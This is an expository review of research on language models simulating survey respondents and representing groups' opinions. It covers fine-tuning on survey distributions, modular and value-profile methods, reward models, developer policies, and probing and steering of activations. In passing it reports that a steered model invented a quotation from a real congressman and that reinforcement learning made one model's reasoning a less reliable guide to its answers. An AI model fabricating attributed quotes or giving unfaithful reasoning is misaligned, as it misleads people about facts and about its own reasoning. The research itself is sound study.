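Defenders of simulated respondents reply that many uses don't need realistic individuals. A company comparing the appeal of two products to young and old customers needs the typical answer for each group, and disagreement within the groups only makes that answer harder to find. Suchecki and Florès found that the models' answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for a given background (0.59 and 0.55) than real individuals' answers did (0.44). They consider simulated respondents suitable for testing draft questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population, but not for representing particular people or studying differences within a segment.

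*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) supports this view. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and GPT-5.4 and the people placed similar value on several features of a life. A model whose answers had no spread could predict individuals this well, because when most people say "yes", always guessing "yes" is right more often than guessing a realistic mixture of answers.

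The reply holds only if the averages are right. On the European questions, the models' averages were off by about half the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the real answers. The averages can also be wrong when researchers test how people respond to a message. In an experiment with news stories about government spending, real readers' opinions on the relevant topic moved by 0.10 standard deviations, while Bang, Kim and Min found that those of Qwen's ordinary personas moved by 0.64.

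Researchers also need a realistic estimate of how much answers vary to choose a sample size. The number of people needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who relied on simulated answers with half the real standard deviation would recruit a quarter of the people needed.

Links between answers matter in research on how one thing leads to another. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models complete a workplace questionnaire as real Lithuanian employees. The models generally got the direction of relationships right, which may be enough for a pilot study. But the simulated data showed a statistically significant indirect effect of one factor on another through a third on four of seven pathways where the real data showed none.

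## Training models to take a requested group's perspective

A persona prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Developers can also train a model to represent groups, or build a larger system around it, but first they have to decide what counts as a good answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three kinds of pluralism to aim for.

### Three kinds of pluralism

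A model with Overton pluralism sets out all the reasonable answers to a question, such as whether the government should raise the tax on petrol. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

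A model with steerable pluralism answers from the perspective the user names, such as a rural commuter's. A model with distributional pluralism instead gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 40 per cent of a country supports a tax rise, the model supports it 40 per cent of the time.

A model can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. A fair summary of three positions doesn't show how many people hold each one. A model that always gives a group's most common answer takes the requested side but leaves out everyone in the group who disagrees. A model can also match a whole population's answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages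 still gets the overall figure of 50 per cent right.

Wu and Bodhwani also warn against treating any response to a group label as success. They suggest measuring how much closer the label brings the model to the group:

$$\Delta_g=D(P_0,P_g)-D(P_{s=g},P_g)$$

Here $P_g$ is the group's real opinion distribution, $P_0$ is the model's distribution without the label, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution with the label, and $D$ is a distance between distributions. $\Delta_g$ is negative when the label makes the match worse. On Durmus and colleagues' question about sex between unmarried adults, naming Russia gave a $\Delta_g$ of about −13 points (30 minus 43).

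All three aims require someone to make a choice about values. Overton pluralism requires deciding which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice can make a fringe view look as well supported as a mainstream one. Steerable pluralism requires deciding which perspectives a model may take, and distributional pluralism requires deciding which population it should match.

### Training on survey distributions

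Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, trained models directly on survey results. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairings of a question with one group's real answers. They used 3,229 of the questions, all from Pew, to train four base models on 22 American groups. The input names a group and asks a question, and the output is the model's next-token probability for each answer. Training reduces this loss:

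$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_a p_H(a\mid q,g)\,\log\frac{p_H(a\mid q,g)}{p_\theta(a\mid q,g)}\right]$$

The share of group $g$ that chose answer $a$ to question $q$ is $p_H$, and the model's probability for that answer is $p_\theta$. The loss is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when the model gives a very low probability to an answer that many people chose. If a group splits 70 to 30, a prediction of 99 to 1 has a loss of 0.78, while an even split has a loss of only 0.08. Training therefore discourages the overconfidence that makes many models' next-token probabilities poor predictions.

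Suh and colleagues tested the models on OpinionQA questions from Pew polls that were not in the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the Wasserstein distances between the models' answers and the real ones, as a range across the four models.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
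| Persona prompt, no training | 0.138–0.173 | 0.160–0.206 |
| After training on SubPOP | 0.094–0.106 | 0.096–0.121 |
| A random sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32 to 40 per cent compared with this prompt. It also helped with groups that were not in the training data. For Llama-2-7B, it closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap between the prompted model and a random sample of real people for the 22 training groups, and 45 per cent for age groups, which were not among them. The model must therefore already have contained some information about how age relates to opinions, such as the views of people over 65.

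Such uniform gains could also mean that the model had mostly learned how Americans in general answer polls. To check, the researchers gave the model one education level and compared its predictions with the real answers of people at another. After training, the error was larger when the two levels were further apart, much as the differences between real groups' answers are, even though four of the six levels were not in the training data. Before training, the error showed no such pattern. The trained model was therefore using the education label, but this check doesn't show how much of the overall gain came from using it.

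A large gap remains. The researchers estimate that lowering Mistral-7B's distance on OpinionQA from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data. The loss also treats each question separately, so it doesn't directly train a model to learn the links between a person's opinions.

### A separate model for each community

An earlier system, from Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, keeps a separate model for each community. The researchers trained six copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on news and social media from the American left, centre and right. Each of these community models writes a comment on the user's question, and a main model then uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarise them all, which serves Overton pluralism. To take a requested perspective, it picks the comment that fits best and bases its answer on that. To match a population, it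 produces a separate set of probabilities after reading each comment, and the system averages them:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_k w_k\,P(y\mid x,m_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the comment from community $k$, and $w_k$ is that community's weight, such as its share of registered voters.

This design works with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, as long as they can see the model's token probabilities. Developers can also add a model for a neglected community without changing the others. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on texts about Asian or African culture, the system's answers for countries on that continent moved 5 to 7 per cent closer to the real ones.

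With ChatGPT as the main model, the system identified a group's most common answer on OpinionQA 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for ChatGPT alone. With Llama 2 13B, the figure rose from 44.8 to 50.8 per cent. The gains were largest for political parties, which is unsurprising given the six models' training data. None of the six represents widows or retired people, so a request for a retired widow's view still gets a comment from a model trained on political news or Reddit.

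The main model's summaries also fell short, reflecting on average only about half of the comments it received. The result of the averaging depends, too, on how the designers divide society into communities. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every community has equal weight, splitting one into two gives its views more influence even if no one's views change.

Suh and colleagues ran this system on their own OpinionQA test. It misidentified a group's most common answer 55.6 per cent of the time, down from 72.7 per cent with a prompt alone. But its distance from the real distributions was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 obtained by giving every answer an equal share. The researchers partly attributed this to the post-trained main model, which concentrates its probability on very few answers. The system was better than prompting at identifying a group's most common view, but still very poor at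 reproducing disagreement within the group.

### Rewarding correct reasoning

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, trained a single model to reason before answering. The prompt contains a situation, a perspective and a list of possible answers. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses an answer, which earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes reasoning and answers that earned the reward more likely.

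On OpinionQA, the correct answer is the group's most common answer. The other test, Value Kaleidoscope, involves no groups. It pairs a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with a value, such as the right to life, and the model has to decide whether the value supports the action, opposes it or does neither. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
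| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no training | 62.4% | 53.5% |
| Modular Pluralism | 63.3% | – |
| Training to answer directly | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Training on human-written reasoning | 78.7% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 72.3% |

The 18-point lead over Modular Pluralism is an unfair comparison of the two designs because only the trained models had learned from correct answers in the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their method, unlike Modular Pluralism, needs such answers. Training to answer directly accounts for most of the gain, and reinforcement learning adds another four or five points. However, Modular Pluralism's six community models also gave Llama almost no advantage over reasoning alone.

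After reinforcement learning, Llama's reasoning became a less reliable guide to its answers on opinion questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the reasoning without being told the group, and identified Llama's answer in 79 per cent of OpinionQA cases before reinforcement learning and 70 per cent afterwards. The researchers read 20 of the unclear cases from Value Kaleidoscope, and in all of them Llama had weighed several viewpoints before choosing one.

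A more basic drawback is that the reward, like any accuracy score, is highest when the model always gives the group's most common answer. Training on it therefore improves steerable pluralism in a narrow sense but pushes the model away from distributional pluralism.

### Describing people by their values

Demographic labels such as "woman" or "Southerner" reveal little about what a person cares about. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a value profile, a written description of a person's values. One model writes the profile from some of the person's earlier answers. A second model, trained for the task, uses only the profile to predict how the person will answer other questions.

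The researchers measured how much a description $d$ of a person improves the predictions:

$$I(d)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,d)$$

The first term is the average loss when a model predicts answer $Y$ to question $X$ without any information about the person, and the second is the average loss when it is also given the description. On four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information in the answers they summarised. They also beat demographic descriptions on every dataset that included demographics except OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly informative. Combining profiles with demographics usually worked best.

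Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues sorted people into a few clusters and gave everyone in a cluster the same descriptive profile. On OpinionQA, two profiles kept 51 per cent of the useful information, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Shared profiles kept much less of the information on hate speech and moral judgements. A few broad types may cover much of the predictable disagreement about politics. The researchers could not tell whether the other subjects are more varied or their method had missed the right clusters.

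In *ValueFlow*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) built profiles of groups instead of individuals, using fixed lists of values such as benevolence, security and tradition. For each of 22 American groups, they took 5 per cent of the OpinionQA data, scored how strongly the answers expressed each value, and combined the scores into a profile. They then put the profile in the prompt and asked models for the group's most common answer.

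| Model | Group label | Modular Pluralism | Value profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.6% | 39.3% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 43.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 56.8% | 47.7% | 59.1% |

The largest improvement was Phi-4's on religious groups, from 44.5 to 57.4 per cent. But both Phi-4 and GLM-4 did better with the plain label for regions and education levels, and GLM-4 also did slightly better with it for party and ideology. Unlike the labels, the profiles contained information from the groups' real answers, so some of their advantage may come from the extra data rather than from describing people by their values.

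A model must also be able to follow a profile. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues asked ten models to express or reject particular values at different strengths. Grok-4 and Gemma 3 changed a great deal, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when asked to reject values such as benevolence. When a prompt set targets for five values at once, the value with the strongest positive target dominated, and the models mostly expressed the values they were supposed to reject less strongly instead of rejecting them. A model's answer may therefore reflect a much simpler version of a profile with many values.

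### One component per group or one vocabulary for everyone

Modular Pluralism needs a separate component for each community. Value profiles describe every person or group in the same vocabulary, so a single model can represent a new group given only a new description. SubPOP also uses a single model for all groups, but identifies them by ordinary labels.

Modular Pluralism performs worse than the single-model methods above in every direct comparison. It also performs worse than *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), another method built on a shared vocabulary. VISPA picks the six values most relevant to a question from a list of 31, then writes a comment from the standpoint of each by changing a single model's activations along a direction associated with that value. The table compares VISPA with Modular Pluralism and with Ethos, in which one model plays several personas. All three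 used Llama 2 13B as the main model.

| Test | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant values covered | 22.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Accuracy for a requested perspective | 34.5% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Distance from real distributions | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

VISPA has a clear advantage over both only in matching distributions. Ethos did as well as VISPA on the other two tests without a list of values, so replacing the community models seems to have mattered more than adopting a shared vocabulary. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues also found that changing a model's activations gave only limited control over the values it expressed.

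Separate components may not always be worse. Researchers proposing a rival method made the later comparisons, and their versions of Modular Pluralism scored lower than the original. Feng and colleagues reported accuracy above 50 per cent for requested perspectives with Llama 2 13B, compared with 34.5 per cent in Zheng and colleagues' test, though the two tests may have used different questions. The community models were also small and were trained on news and social media instead of survey answers. A fairer test would train both designs on the same survey data. OpinionGPT, which has a separate add-on for each group, matched most groups' answers to single questions better than persona prompts did.

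### Reward models mostly ignore the requested group

Developers often train assistants using a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. They train this model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. If the reward model ignores the group named in a prompt, it will favour the same answer for a Democrat as for a Republican, and training will do little to teach the assistant to answer differently for each.

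Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on OpinionQA. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare them with a group's real answers. Elle named the group using the same three prompt styles as Santurkar and colleagues.

In most cases, the reward models matched a group better when the prompt did not name it. The differences were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. The models also tended to favour the same groups, and best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

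Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, and companies' private reward models may behave differently. Reward models normally score full replies to users, so a multiple-choice survey is an unusual task for them. Even so, the result suggests that developers may not be able to train an assistant on group perspectives simply by adding a label to the prompts given to its reward model.

### What developers want their models to do

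A model may also fail to represent a group because its developer trained it not to. Claude 4 Sonnet responded only slightly to requests to reject benevolence, possibly because of such training rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules indicate what they intend.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

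Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two rules from an earlier version of the spec that bear directly on contested views. One told models to assume an objective point of view, and the other told them to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Users could override both, so an assistant would be neutral by default but could argue one side on request. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar in philosophy and practice, so this approach has probably survived.

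Anthropic trains its Claude models to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. This principle comes from Claude's constitution, which Anthropic calls the final authority on what it wants the models to be, though it admits their behaviour may not always match it. Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained models to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues and not to write material for political advertising or propaganda. A model with these traits might readily predict how Republicans would answer a survey but refuse to write a Republican campaign advertisement, although both tasks use the same knowledge.

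In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* explains that AI graders checked whether a model engaged equally with both prompts in a pair, whether it acknowledged opposing arguments and whether it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness. The test does not compare the replies with what either side believes, so a model could score well by writing equally detailed caricatures of both.

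The choice of grader also matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes repeating part of the test with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders' ratings differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the replies was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. There is also no consensus on what political bias in an AI system is, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) points out, and a model that sticks to the facts can look biased when the facts favour one side.

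## Where group information sits inside a model and whether answers use it

A model that describes Republicans badly may have little information about them, or it may have the information and not use it. Researchers can't tell which from its replies alone, so they examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds its results to the list. Mistral-7B, an open model that appears in several of these studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, so "Democrat" at the start of a prompt can affect the answer at the end. After the last layer, an output step called the unembedding turns the final list into a probability for each possible next token.

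A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to infer something, such as the speaker's political party, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning, such as a mention of Protestants.

Finding group information with these tools doesn't show that the model uses it. Robbani therefore separates three properties. Group information is readable if a probe can recover it, faithfully arranged if groups with similar opinions have similar activations, and used if the model's answers depend on it.

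### Can a probe read a group's opinions?

Some early work looked for a single left–right scale. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three open chat models to write statements as each of 552 American politicians. For every attention head, they trained a linear probe to predict the politician's score on DW-NOMINATE, a widely used scale of ideology based on votes in Congress. The most accurate probes were mainly those trained on heads in the middle layers.

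The same probes then predicted the political slant of news outlets when the models wrote as those outlets. Probes that had only memorised facts about individual politicians could not have done this.

A group's answers to hundreds of questions contain much more than a position on one scale. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang trained probes to predict the full opinion distributions of 22 demographic groups (*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, ICLR 2026). The probes' predictions were 52 to 66 per cent closer to people's answers than the models' own outputs. Probing was competitive with retraining a model on survey data and took nearly 300 times less computation.

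Papernotes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, an automated summary of the study, gives more detail about the method. According to this summary, the researchers used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each prompt named a group and asked a survey question. From the activations $x$, the probe predicted the share of the group that chose each answer $k$:

$$\hat\pi[k]=\frac{\exp(\theta_k\cdot x)}{\sum_j\exp(\theta_j\cdot x)}$$

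The researchers fitted the weights $\theta$ to real answers to some questions and tested the probe on others.

Jahanparast and colleagues found that group information builds up rapidly in the middle layers, and they traced the models' poor outputs to the unembedding. Papernotes reports that probes on the last layer worked as well as those on any other layer, so the information was still present there. Retraining only the unembedding reduced the error of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs by 61.8 per cent on two-option questions and 46.4 per cent on three-option questions.

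This experiment is less independent of the probes than it seems. Retraining the unembedding on survey results is much like training another probe on the last layer, because the unembedding has the same form as the formula above, with a set of weights for each token instead of each answer. Both results show that a linear predictor can produce good answers from the activations. But both predictors were trained on real survey answers, and part of their success may come from that training.

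The study's error measure, as Papernotes describes it, could also exaggerate the gain. Suh and colleagues used the same measure for training, and it penalises overconfidence heavily, so a probe could remove much of the error just by learning to avoid extreme predictions.

Robbani tested this explanation on Mistral-7B with the Wasserstein distance, which penalizes overconfidence less. Softening the model's probabilities reduced its error for groups defined by age and party only from 0.300 to 0.298, while a probe reduced it to 0.211. Overconfidence therefore can't explain all of probes' advantage, at least in that model.

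A gap between activations and outputs also occurs on questions unrelated to groups. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) found that some layers represent the probability of the correct answer separately from the probability of the answer the model is about to give. Part of the gap on opinion surveys may therefore reflect a general difficulty with multiple-choice questions.

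A study of elections avoided training its probes on survey answers. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, used parties' stated positions from voting-advice websites, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. The probes gave them a direction for each party, and they searched the model for components that push its output along that direction. The output of one part of a layer is a sum

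$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed vector and $m_i$ depends on the prompt. The researchers kept the vectors that pointed strongly towards or away from a party and that, in a test, affected the probability of the party's name. They then gave the model descriptions of voters, recorded the values of $m_i$ and combined them into predicted support for each party.

Ball and colleagues compared these predictions with surveys from six national elections, using seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The internal signal often matched the surveys more closely than the output probabilities did, but the advantage varied by model, party and country. In many countries it was better for traits such as age and education, while results for opinions, such as a view on immigration, differed more between countries. The probes had learned only what parties stand for, so any link between a voter's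 age and a party had to come from the model.

### Does the model arrange groups as surveys do?

A model could have accurate figures for every group without storing similar groups close together, which Robbani compares to a phone book. To see whether Mistral-7B has something more like a map, Robbani measured the distance between groups in two ways.

The survey distance between groups $i$ and $j$ is the average Wasserstein distance between their answers to the Pew questions they share:

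$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{|Q_{ij}|}\sum_{q\in Q_{ij}}\mathrm{WD}\left(p_i^{(q)},p_j^{(q)}\right)$$

The model distance is the difference between the activations for the two groups when the prompt only describes the group, for example as Democrats aged 30 to 49. Much as da Silva and colleagues did with models' answers, Robbani then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, where 1 is a perfect match.

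Robbani compared 1,089 locations in the model, including all 1,024 attention heads. With that many, some would match the survey by chance: even with the groups' labels shuffled, the best head could reach a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.46. Robbani therefore chose the best head using part of the data and scored it on the rest. The first results column in the table shows these scores as a range from two ways of splitting the data. The other columns show results for a single head in layer 11, before and after the prompt includes a survey question.

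| Groups defined by | Best head | Layer 11 head, group only | Layer 11 head, with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

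Mistral-7B has something like a map of the groups, but it is less accurate for groups that involve race, and it becomes much weaker for five of the six types once the model has a question to answer. The high correlations therefore describe what the model computes when it reads about a group more than what it computes when it answers for one.

Some of the match comes from the wording of the labels. Income brackets and education levels have a natural order, and a small program that compared only the wording reached a correlation of 0.64 for those groups. After Robbani adjusted for wording, the layer 11 head's correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. Most of the other correlations changed much less. For race and religion, the adjusted correlation was 0.23, too low to rule out chance.

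Another model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern, although its best match was at a different head. Results were again weakest for groups defined by race and religion.

Research on other tasks suggests why race is hard to place on such a map. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied three open models using toxic statements and hospital notes. They found that information about race and ethnicity was spread over many units and mixed with geography, language and stereotypes. For example, one unit in Llama-3.1-8B that they linked to Asian identity mainly promoted Chinese surnames.

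*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found no clear race features in a model, even though changing the model's activations showed that racial information affected its credit decisions. The information may have been spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

Robbani's map is fairly compact. At one layer, after Robbani removed what all the groups' activations had in common, three directions accounted for 63 per cent of the remaining variation among the 169 groups, as the shared-dimensions account predicts. However, Robbani built all the groups from only seven attributes and described them in otherwise identical prompts, so little in the prompts could have made the activations vary in more complicated ways.

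#### Party as a direction

Political party is one dimension a model might use to place groups. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for information about party in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The earliest layers contained little, but a probe could identify party well from layer 14 onwards. Given one tweet from each party, the probe at layer 18 would rank the Republican's tweet as more Republican 94.5 per cent of the time.

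When Tam asked the model directly, it named the right party for only 64.4 per cent of the tweets. This accuracy is not directly comparable with the gap Tam reports between the parties' probe scores. But if each party's scores form a bell curve, a gap of that size would let a simple cut-off classify about 83 per cent of tweets correctly. The probe had an advantage, however, because it learned from labelled tweets.

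Tam doubts that a single axis captures everything the model represents about party, partly because a simpler axis, drawn from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one, ranked pairs correctly only 71.5 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because the trained probe also uses a single axis. The probe may do better because it excludes differences in topic or style unrelated to party.

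Better evidence comes from removing the party component while the model writes. Some answers became neutral, but others still leaned left or right. The model completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a step back for patient care, while its text about repealing Obamacare leaned left. Tam suggests that these leanings may have remained because a general lean is spread throughout the model, party occupies more than one dimension, or later layers restore what the intervention removed.

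Political views do not all lie on one scale. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, which is commonly described as far right but supports left-leaning economic policies. They trained separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. In Llama 3 8B, activations for statements favouring free markets, usually associated with the right, overlapped with those for statements favouring civil liberty, which the researchers classed as left-leaning.

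The researchers could use the four directions to detect a statement's political leaning and to change what the models wrote. But they chose the four dimensions in advance, so this doesn't show that a model naturally represents politics along them.

#### How a persona changes other concepts

A persona can also affect how a model relates other concepts to one another. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, gave eight models a liberal or conservative persona and compared directions such as "soft–hard" and "collective–individual". A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, "collective" and "strong" had a similarity of 0.35 under the liberal persona and almost none under the conservative one. "Hard" and "conservative" had a similarity of 0.39 under the conservative persona and 0.08 under the liberal one.

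These changes were similar across the eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also resembled the differences between simple word models the researchers trained separately on liberal and conservative texts, with a correlation of 0.64. The personas therefore seem to bring out real differences in how liberals and conservatives use words.

A direction that represents a concept under one persona may represent something slightly different under another, which is a problem for probes. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, without giving the model a persona. When the model took on a political persona, the same probes gave politically slanted readings of controversial statements.

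### Do answers depend on the arrangement?

The simplest way to test whether answers use group information is to change the group named in the prompt. Robbani replaced the entire identity in Mistral-7B's prompt, for example turning a young Democrat into an older Republican, and read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters. On average, using the right identity instead of the wrong one brought the prediction only 0.004 closer to the group's real answers, which is less than 2 per cent of the total error of about 0.37.

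This percentage makes the effect look smaller than a comparison with the real differences between groups would, because the total error includes everything the model gets wrong about Americans in general, which no change of identity could fix. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 were 11 points apart in the survey, and the model's answers for them were 1.7 points apart. That is 15 per cent of the real difference, which is still poor.

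The effect also depended on the questions and the groups. On a second set of questions, changing the identity moved the answers by an average of 3.2 per cent of the error. The figure was 9.2 per cent for groups defined by race and ideology, although the model's map of those groups was one of the weakest, and 1.0 per cent for education and income, where the map was among the best.

A post-trained version of Mistral-7B responded slightly more, at 3.9 per cent. Its answers for a group were closer to that group's real views than to the other group's in 64 per cent of pairs, but its overall error was nearly twice as large.

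Other models respond to identity far more strongly. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' simulated answers. Robbani's result therefore doesn't hold for all language models. It may also depend on reading the answer from letter probabilities, since Liu and colleagues found that these can differ from the percentages a model gives for the same group.

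A model's answers can change a lot with the identity it is given and still misrepresent how real groups differ. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated people with Korean survey data. It found that they matched the direction of real differences between demographic groups in 49 of 110 cases and reversed it in 51, with ties in the other ten.

#### Changing the activations directly

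Robbani also copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. If the map controls what the model answers, this should move its answers towards the second group's views, most clearly for the groups that the model maps well.

Copying all 32 heads in layer 11 had its clearest effect on groups defined by race and ideology, producing 42 per cent of the shift from changing the whole identity in the prompt. This was the layer's only result that remained significant after Robbani corrected for the number of tests. For groups defined by age and party, one of the best-mapped types, the effect was similar in proportion but less certain. For groups defined by education and income, no layer had a reliable effect.

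Copying only the head with the good map never produced a reliable shift toward the second group's real views. Compared with copying a random head, it moved answers away from those views in all 12 race and religion pairs that Robbani tested.

So the clearest effect came from a type of group with a poor map. But Robbani changed only one layer at a time in nearly all of these tests. If a model stores the same information in several layers, the unchanged layers could have made up for the change. With only 12 pairs for each type of group, the tests could also have missed modest effects.

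Tam's party direction had a much more visible effect on what Llama 3.1 8B wrote. Tam pushed the model's activations along this direction while it completed 150 political sentences. The model described Medicare for All as fair and effective when pushed to the left, but called it a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed to the right, and supported the second claim with a made-up quotation attributed to a real Republican congressman.

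Some results did not match the expected party position. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right, and a push to the left produced an attack on adding seats to the Supreme Court. Tam describes patterns and examples but does not count how many of the 150 completions changed sides, so the study shows that the direction can affect the model's text but does not show how reliably it does so.

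Jahanparast and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in a model's attention heads that respond selectively to different groups. Changing these features moved the model's survey answers closer to those of one group or another.

According to Papernotes, the researchers chose features by how well they indicated which group the prompt mentioned. A feature chosen this way could represent little more than the word "Protestant", so the change in the answers is important evidence that the feature does more than detect a label.

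### How the two studies can both be right

Jahanparast and colleagues conclude that models contain far more information about opinions than their answers show. Robbani finds that models represent groups fairly well internally but make little use of this information when answering. The two studies largely agree on what probes can read from a model. In Robbani's study, the probes' predictions were 22 to 30 per cent closer to the survey results than Mistral-7B's own answers were.

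A probe can achieve this without distinguishing between groups. Suppose that 70 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans favour a policy:

| Prediction | Democrats | Republicans | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's answer | 95% | 95% | 35 points |
| Probe | 60% | 60% | 10 points |

The probe predicts the same answer for both parties, yet it removes 71 per cent of the error because it has learned how Americans in general respond to the question.

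Robbani's results suggest this is most of what the probes had learned. For groups defined by age and party, the error was 0.300 for the model's answers and 0.211 for a probe, but only 0.133 for a group-blind baseline that averaged the real answers of the other groups. The baseline beat every probe in the study.

A probe that loses to this demanding baseline may still capture some information about groups, so Robbani also checked whether the probes ranked groups correctly on each question, from most to least in favour. Because surveys sample a limited number of people, two perfectly accurate surveys of the same size would have a correlation of 0.81 to 0.86. Probes on the whole of layer 11 scored 0.02 to 0.07 and the model's own answers scored 0.06 to 0.11, so the probes had no advantage on this test.

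A model can have a good map of groups and still fail in this way. Robbani compared the map with differences averaged over as many as 300 questions. A model may represent Mormons and evangelical Protestants as similar, and atheists as very different from both, but be unable to tell whether Mormons or evangelicals are more opposed to a particular policy.

The probes may also have missed some group information because they were linear. A linear probe adds up separate contributions from the activations, so if a model stores the group and the question separately, the probe can only push a group's answers towards the same option on every question. It can't push Democrats towards "yes" on one policy and "no" on another unless the model has already combined the group with the question. Papernotes reports that more flexible probes did no better in Jahanparast and colleagues' study, but that comparison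 measured total error, not the order of groups.

The experiments that changed activations also measured different things. Robbani checked whether answers moved towards a group's real survey results. As Papernotes describes it, Jahanparast and colleagues' score measured how far answers moved from the model's own answers for one group towards its answers for another. On average, changing the features moved answers 44 per cent of the way, and 94 per cent when switching from people without a high-school education to college graduates. Even 94 per cent would be a small change if the model's answers for the two groups were almost the same.

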